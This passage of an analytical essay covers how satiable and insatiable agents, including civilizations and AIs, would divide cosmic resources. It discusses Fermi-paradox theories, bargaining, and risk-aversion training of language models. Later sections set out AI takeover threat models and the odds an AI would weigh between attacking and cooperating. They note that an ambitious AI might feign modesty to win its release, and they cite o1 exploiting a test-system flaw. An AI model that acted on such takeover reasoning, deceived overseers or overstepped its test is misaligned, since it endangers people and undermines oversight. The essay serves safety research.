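Expansionist civilizations might also destroy themselves or change their minds. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from evidence that a city's growth, productivity and energy use rise faster than in proportion to its population. A simple version of the mathematics is

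dN/dt = kN^β,

where N is population, k is a constant and β is greater than 1. Unlike ordinary exponential growth, this reaches infinity after a finite time, equal to 1/(k(β − 1)N^(β − 1)). No real population can do that, so the city must innovate its way out or collapse. Each innovation restarts the clock, but a larger population then has less time. If β is 1.2, a population that is 100 times larger at one restart than at the last has only 40% as long until the next crisis.

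Wong and Bartlett suggest that a whole planet can become, in effect, one connected city, and that its crises will eventually come faster than it can innovate. In their view, it must then either collapse or redirect itself toward stability. They describe the stable state as one in which "cosmic expansion is no longer a goal" (quoted in Space.com's *Why have aliens never visited Earth?*). A published reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, questions whether collapse and stability are almost always the only outcomes, and argues that civilizations have a better chance of continuing to grow, with periods of reorganization.

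Even if the theory is right about most civilizations, it has the same gap as the idea that rapid growth is unsustainable, because a civilization could launch probes before its final crisis. Settlers light years apart could hardly behave like one connected city, so the mechanism that doomed their home wouldn't obviously apply to them. A civilization that chose stability would still have to stop its dissenters from launching probes.

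Older theories of restraint have the same weakness. Hanson quotes the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who thought aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves with their own weapons. They wrote that the survivors would be peaceful, and that this would have to hold "with very high precision" for every state and every individual. A process that works by killing off most aggressive civilizations is unlikely to be that precise. Ivliev describes a 2026 proposal by Sergey Popov in which rational AI advisers talk civilizations out of expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev replies that AI would also make expansion cheap and useful for science and insurance, and doubts that every civilization would then refuse.

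One mechanism can stop expansion even if only most settlers, rather than all of them, hold back. Geoffrey Landis proposed that each settlement can reach only a few new systems and that some settlements never send out ships. If each settlement can reach five new systems, and fewer than one in five of the settlements founded there send out ships of their own, each generation is on average smaller than the last and the expansion dies out. But this works only if ships can't travel far. If a settlement can reach 10^11 systems, one willing successor in 10^11 is enough to continue the expansion.

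### What the silent sky can tell us

Astronomers have found no sign of an expanding civilization. Olson reports that the largest search so far looked for waste heat from about 100,000 nearby galaxies and found no galaxy-spanning civilization. In *The Great Filter* (1998), Hanson infers that dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of ever giving rise to lasting, expanding life. The unlikely step could come early, if life or intelligence hardly ever arises, or late, if civilizations hardly ever expand.

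We can't use the silence to distinguish between these explanations, because the number of expanding civilizations is the number of civilizations multiplied by the fraction that expand. A million civilizations that each had a one-in-a-million chance of expanding would produce one expander on average, the same as a single civilization that was certain to expand. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, by Olson and Ord (2021), also treats the fraction as unknown.

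The more civilizations arose early enough and close enough to have reached us by now, the smaller each one's chance of expanding must have been for us to have an even chance of finding our galaxy untouched. The table shows the highest chance each could have had, for different numbers of civilizations.

| Earlier civilizations within reach | Highest chance that each one expands |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
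| 10 | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 million | 0.00007% |

If only a few other civilizations existed, ordinary differences in values could explain why we see no sign of them, but if there were a million, something would have to restrain practically all of them. Armstrong and Sandberg's work makes the lack of signs harder to explain, because if probes can cross between galaxies, we have to count civilizations from millions of galaxies, not only our own.

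Expanders may also exist where we can't see them. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls civilizations "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" otherwise. A contented civilization that stayed home would be quiet.

If life must pass n very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as t^n. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Since many stars will far outlive the Sun, we would expect nearly all advanced life to appear long after us. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that loud civilizations are filling the universe, so a species like ours can only arise in places these civilizations haven't reached. Fitting their model to the date we appeared, they estimate that loud civilizations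 already control 40% to 50% of the universe, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

We would see none of them if they travelled fast enough. Light from a civilization's first expansion arrives only slightly ahead of its probes, so in most places where we could have seen expanders, they would already have reached us and prevented us from evolving. If v is their speed and c the speed of light, Olson puts the chance that at least one is visible at

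1 − v^3/c^3.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Chance that at least one is visible |
|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 99% | 3% |

The formula relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favours theories on which more observers like us exist. Olson considers this the weakest part of the argument. But the geometry, which doesn't depend on this assumption, means that an empty sky is poor evidence against fast, distant expanders.

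Hanson and colleagues assume that loud, expanding civilizations start out as quiet ones. If civilizations must pass six hard evolutionary steps and loud ones expand at near the speed of light, we should expect another quiet civilization to have existed in the Milky Way only if there are more than 10,000 quiet ones for every loud one. To expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to exceed ten million to one, if each lasts a million years. Contented civilizations might last far longer, so the figure of 10,000 seems fairer to them. It falls to about 1,250 if loud civilizations expand at half the speed of light. Even then, more than 99.9% of civilizations would have to stay quiet, whether because they were satisfied, died out or couldn't leave.

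Direct searches hardly limit how common civilizations with modest wants could be. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, cited in Hanson's 1998 paper, found none with even 1% of its light blocked by surrounding matter. But 1% of the Sun's output is about 300 billion times the power humanity controls, so a comfortable society could live around any of those stars without our noticing. Unused starlight isn't clear evidence of modest wants either, because in Hanson's race a wave of settlers could have passed through long ago, taken the resources that supported rapid growth and left the stars shining. He expects such a wave to have left rubbish behind, though, and its front should be visible somewhere in the distance.

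Enforcement could explain the silence without any agreement among civilizations. A single early civilization with modest wants might have posted monitors everywhere to stop others from expanding. Ivliev thinks quiet expanders would probably have left some trace in or near the Solar System, and counts the lack of any known trace as evidence that no old civilization of this kind was within range. That evidence is weak for now, because a ten-kilogram machine among the asteroids would be very easy to miss.

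Hanson or one of his co-authors ran a Twitter poll whose median answer implied about a 40% chance that humanity becomes loud. If ten earlier civilizations within reach had each had the same chance, the probability that none expanded would be 0.6%. Anyone who finds 40% plausible and thinks humanity is typical should therefore attribute the silence mainly to civilizations being rare.

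## Bargains between agents who want a little and agents who want everything

Agents with linear values may end up with most of space, but they don't have to fight satiable agents for it. The two want such different amounts that a deal could give each nearly everything it wants. Whether they would accept it depends on how each compares a guaranteed share with a chance of getting more.

Suppose an agent can either take one galaxy for certain or gamble on getting the whole reachable universe, with nothing if it loses. It should gamble if its chance of winning is higher than the value of the galaxy divided by the value of the reachable universe. For the linear agent that threshold is 5 × 10^-11, so it would give up its galaxy for a one-in-a-billion chance of everything. The logarithmic agent would need a chance of winning above 52%. The bounded agent with v = R/(R + 1) would gamble only if its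 chance of losing was below one in 100 billion.

### Dividing the universe

Suppose a bounded civilization and a linear one each have an even chance of winning a war for the whole reachable universe. The expected value of war to each is then half its maximum. If the bounded civilization instead takes the Milky Way and the linear one takes every other galaxy, each gets more than 99.99999999% of its maximum.

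In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future in which most people have common-sense moral views that a utopia in the Milky Way would almost fully satisfy, while a smaller group of total utilitarians settles all the other galaxies. They think a small minority could get this much through trade, just as a millionaire who badly wanted every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them, because most owners would rather have the money.

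Both sides would prefer many divisions to war. The bounded civilization gains from any share larger than one solar system, because one system gives it half its maximum. The linear one gains as long as it keeps more than half the universe. A tough negotiator could therefore leave the bounded civilization with very little. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. Under this rule, the bounded civilization gets about 45 billion systems, or nearly half the Milky Way. A logarithmic civilization in its place would get about 2.3% of the reachable universe, or 460 million galaxies, which would give it 92% of its maximum.

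Differences in attitudes to risk can also make trade worthwhile. Suppose a bounded agent owns two distant galaxies, and each has an independent 30% chance of already belonging to aliens. The agent has a 9% chance of ending up with nothing, so it should swap both galaxies for eleven nearby systems that are certainly free. A linear buyer would gain 1.4 galaxies on average. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people with diminishing returns will trade away most of their resources in deals like this. Linear agents could then gain control of most of space without winning a race or a war.

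### Agreeing before the resources arrive

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of vast new resources should make people less willing to fight over them. He imagines two sides with logarithmic values, each starting with half of the present total. They can either share the new total equally or try to get 90% of it, and a side that tries for 90% and fails gains nothing.

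| Growth in total resources | Gain from an equal share | Gain from 90% | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8% |
| 2 × 10^21 times | 49.0 | 49.6 | 1.2% |

For an agent with logarithmic utility, getting 90% instead of half always adds 0.59, but growth increases what each side would lose if the attempt to get the larger share failed. The last row corresponds roughly to growth from one solar system to the reachable universe. Even there, a linear agent would gain about 80% more from the larger share, so growth gives it no such reason to settle for half.

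The argument works only if the two sides decide about the whole expansion in advance. As Drexler points out, a series of small decisions differs from a single decision about a huge change. Once both sides had their thousandfold gains, they would have no more growth to look forward to, and a larger share would be as tempting as ever.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to agree early. Someone might have strongly diminishing returns from food and housing, but value copies of herself, or shrines in her honour, linearly. Today she would settle for a comfortable life, but once she had one, she would spend everything else on her linear wants, and no modest offer would satisfy her. MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their wealth could earn, which weakly suggests that great wealth does not by itself make people generous.

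### What can spoil a deal

The linear civilization may not keep its promise. Once it has 20 billion galaxies, the Milky Way would add only one part in 20 billion to its holdings, but it would still prefer to have it. It would leave the Milky Way alone only if attacking would lose it more than one galaxy on average. The people living there could therefore deter an attack if they were able to destroy a few of its galaxies in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse think very advanced AI could also make contracts unbreakable. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that an AI might change its own values to make its promises more believable, as long as others could see at least part of those values.

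The same ability would make threats more believable. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, some groups could alter or bind themselves in advance so that they would do things other groups hate unless those groups met their demands. For example, a group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them to extort a group that does. A civilization that wants little for itself but cares about suffering everywhere would be an easy target, because defending its home would not prevent suffering elsewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if groups carried out even a few such threats, the future could lose most of its value on many moral views. They add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to those who do.

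A satiable owner might also leave its share idle. Suppose the two civilizations split the universe in half. The satiable one then has 10^21 systems, and no amount of extra territory could raise its value by more than 10^-21. A linear buyer would have to offer something else, such as protection or information. If the satiable civilization liked keeping its galaxies empty, the buyer might have nothing it wanted, and half the universe would stay unused. The linear civilization therefore has a strong reason to negotiate before the satiable one feels secure. A majority with modest wants could also vote to forbid uses of distant space that a minority valued highly.

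Two civilizations with different linear values have much less to gain from trade. Each values half the universe for certain the same as an even chance of all of it, so they gain nothing by dividing it except avoiding the damage of a war. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals may still do better by compromising than by fighting until one side wins everything. They could also look for a use of resources that both value. For instance, if one wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they might fill their galaxies with people who are both blissful and wise. But this can at most double what each gets from half the universe, and worshippers of two different gods might find no such use.

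Forethought describes a case in which linear agents could gain far more. A million people each own a galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves at 1,000, a galaxy of happy strangers at 1, and a galaxy of someone else's copies at almost nothing. If everyone makes copies, each person gets 1,000. If everyone agrees to create happy strangers instead, each gets a million. But a single owner who broke the agreement and made copies would get 1,000,999, because they would still benefit from everyone else's galaxies. Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to stop people from breaking such voluntary agreements, so the owners would probably need a government that could tax them.

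### Paying an AI to cooperate

People might one day have to bargain with an AI that has goals they didn't intend. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that such an AI's choice depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. Let these values be C, S and F, and let p be its chance of success. The AI should cooperate if

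p < (C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose a failed attack is worth nothing to the AI. If the AI values resources at R/(R + 1), where R is the number of solar systems it controls, and people offer it ten solar systems, it should cooperate unless its chance of success is above 91%. An AI that valued resources linearly and expected to win the reachable universe would turn down a galaxy for any chance of success above one in 20 billion. If people offered nothing and planned to shut the AI down, cooperating would be worth the same as failing, so even the satiable AI would have nothing to lose by attacking.

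Shulman suggests that if nobody can make AIs reliably safe, people could still reduce the danger by building AIs that need few resources to be satisfied and making credible commitments to them. But an AI with a capped goal might still want more resources to check that it had reached the cap.

Several writers proposed in 2025 that people should make deals with misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. *Risk-Averse AIs* adds that developers should first train AIs to have steeply diminishing returns to resources, so that the payments can be small. Its example is an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks people are only 51% likely to pay it as promised. If the AI's utility were linear in resources, even an offer of half the universe wouldn't be enough. With the bounded utility function the paper recommends, an offer worth $394, or about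 10 cents a day, is enough. If the AI were certain of payment, $70 would be enough.

Rival bidders would struggle to win over such an AI. It would prefer the 51% chance of $394 to a rival's offer of the whole universe if it thought the rival was no more than 50% likely to pay. But an AI whose returns diminished too steeply might steal $10 when it was 99% sure of success rather than work for an uncertain $394.

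No payment will deter an AI that thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore relies on deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their own unintended goals and help make later ones safe. A commenter on the paper worries that risk-averse AIs might accept payments only until other AIs take over, and doubts that developers could control risk aversion in an AI whose goals had gone badly wrong.

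Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes satisfying some of an AI's unintended wants without first changing its values. Developers would do this only for wants that take few resources to satisfy, and only if the AI hadn't behaved dangerously and satisfying them wouldn't make it much less useful or more ambitious. The post argues that refusing such wants needlessly makes an enemy of an AI that might have cooperated.

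### What tests of AI models show

Developers can train AIs on small gambles but can't safely offer them a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to imaginary gambles with astronomically large prizes. A small language model chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after the best training methods. At that rate, a model that made each choice independently would have about a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

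In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a cautious character instead of showing models the right answers. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control" and trained two Qwen models and two of Google's Gemma models to behave as if these statements were always in their instructions.

The Gemma models learned the character much more fully than the Qwen models. But when the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on the original format. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of caution.

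All four models also became more likely to say they preferred immediate rewards to later ones. If they really cared less about the distant future, galaxies would appeal to them less. But Dhoot and colleagues didn't intend this change, and the models' stated desire for wealth stayed about the same.

Language models may be cautious without special training. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models an investment task and found all of them risk-averse to some degree, but their preferences changed with the wording of the question. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, also found that most models preferred to split money equally but became more selfish when the researchers hid the social setting. By contrast, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that models have stable attitudes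 to risk that differ from one model to another.

Even perfectly consistent answers would be weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power. A model loses nothing by giving up an imaginary universe, and an ambitious AI that wanted its developers to release it would have good reason to sound modest. Stated preferences might also have no effect on behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found coherent preferences in every model it tested, but treated whether those preferences could serve as incentives as a separate question. If they can't, offering an AI what it says it prefers won't secure its cooperation.

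Small gambles also can't rule out a weak desire for more. Suppose an AI values w dollars' worth of resources at

1 − e^(−0.01w) + w/10^12.

In tests with prizes of up to $1 million, the last term would never add more than one millionth, so the AI would almost always make the same choices as the recommended bounded AI. But at $1 trillion the last term would be worth as much as everything else, and the AI would take a 50% chance of $100 trillion over a certain $1,000. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI with many satiable wants and one insatiable want is insatiable overall.

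### Would a superintelligence spare Earth its sunlight?

Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that the resources of space would keep powerful AIs away from Earth. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If the AI left a gap for light to reach Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault can easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to spend it on something he doesn't care about.

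Yudkowsky also doubts that people could trade their work for the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this doesn't mean that people could produce more from the sunlight than the AI could by using it directly. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but often not enough to pay for their hay.

A satiable AI might stop after taking a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky argues that if one went off to live in the woods with a solar panel, the company that made it would build another. He also thinks training AIs to solve hard problems makes them relentless. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model found that the computer it was supposed to break into hadn't started. o1 used a flaw in the test system to start a new copy of that computer and make it print the answer.

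The example shows persistence, which is different from wanting ever more resources. An AI could work extremely hard to finish one task and want nothing afterwards. *Risk-Averse AIs* similarly argues that diminishing returns determine which gambles an agent accepts and don't necessarily make it work less hard. The argument about companies is stronger, because a thousand contented AIs couldn't protect Earth's sunlight unless they stopped the first ambitious one.

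A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a repost of the essay, agreed that superintelligences that don't care about people won't spare the sunlight. An AI that cared slightly might spare it, and how much it would need to care depends on its value function. The table shows how much value the AI would lose by leaving a gap for the sunlight, on a scale where the first small piece of a solar system is valued at a rate of 1 per system.

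| Value function | If the AI has only the Sun | If the AI has the reachable universe |
|---|---|---|
| v = R | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| v = ln(1 + R) | 2 × 10^-10 | 2 × 10^-31 |
| v = R/(R + 1) | 10^-10 | 10^-52 |

To spare Earth, the linear AI must care about it as much when it has 20 billion galaxies as when it has one star. Yudkowsky is therefore right that abundance elsewhere makes no difference to that AI, but it makes an enormous difference to an AI with diminishing returns, as long as that AI's concern for Earth isn't zero and doesn't shrink as it gets richer.

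Yudkowsky accepts that an AI with some fondness for life on Earth might leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. He points out that such an AI could keep people alive even in a small solar system, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. For the same reason, though, an AI with only slight concern for people might keep everyone alive indoors and take the rest of the sunlight.

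Sunlight may also be a small part of what the AI would give up by leaving people alone. If people had even a one-in-a-billion chance of building a rival AI that took everything, a linear AI that controlled the reachable universe would lose 20 galaxies on average by leaving them free to try. It might let them keep their sunlight but take away their computers to prevent them from building a rival.

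People could get better terms while they were still able to resist. A linear AI that stood to win the reachable universe should agree to leave Earth its sunlight if refusing would raise its risk of defeat by more than about 2 × 10^-31. Almost any real ability to resist would make that bargain worthwhile for the AI. But once people could no longer resist, the AI would gain a little by breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to bind the AI to it before then.
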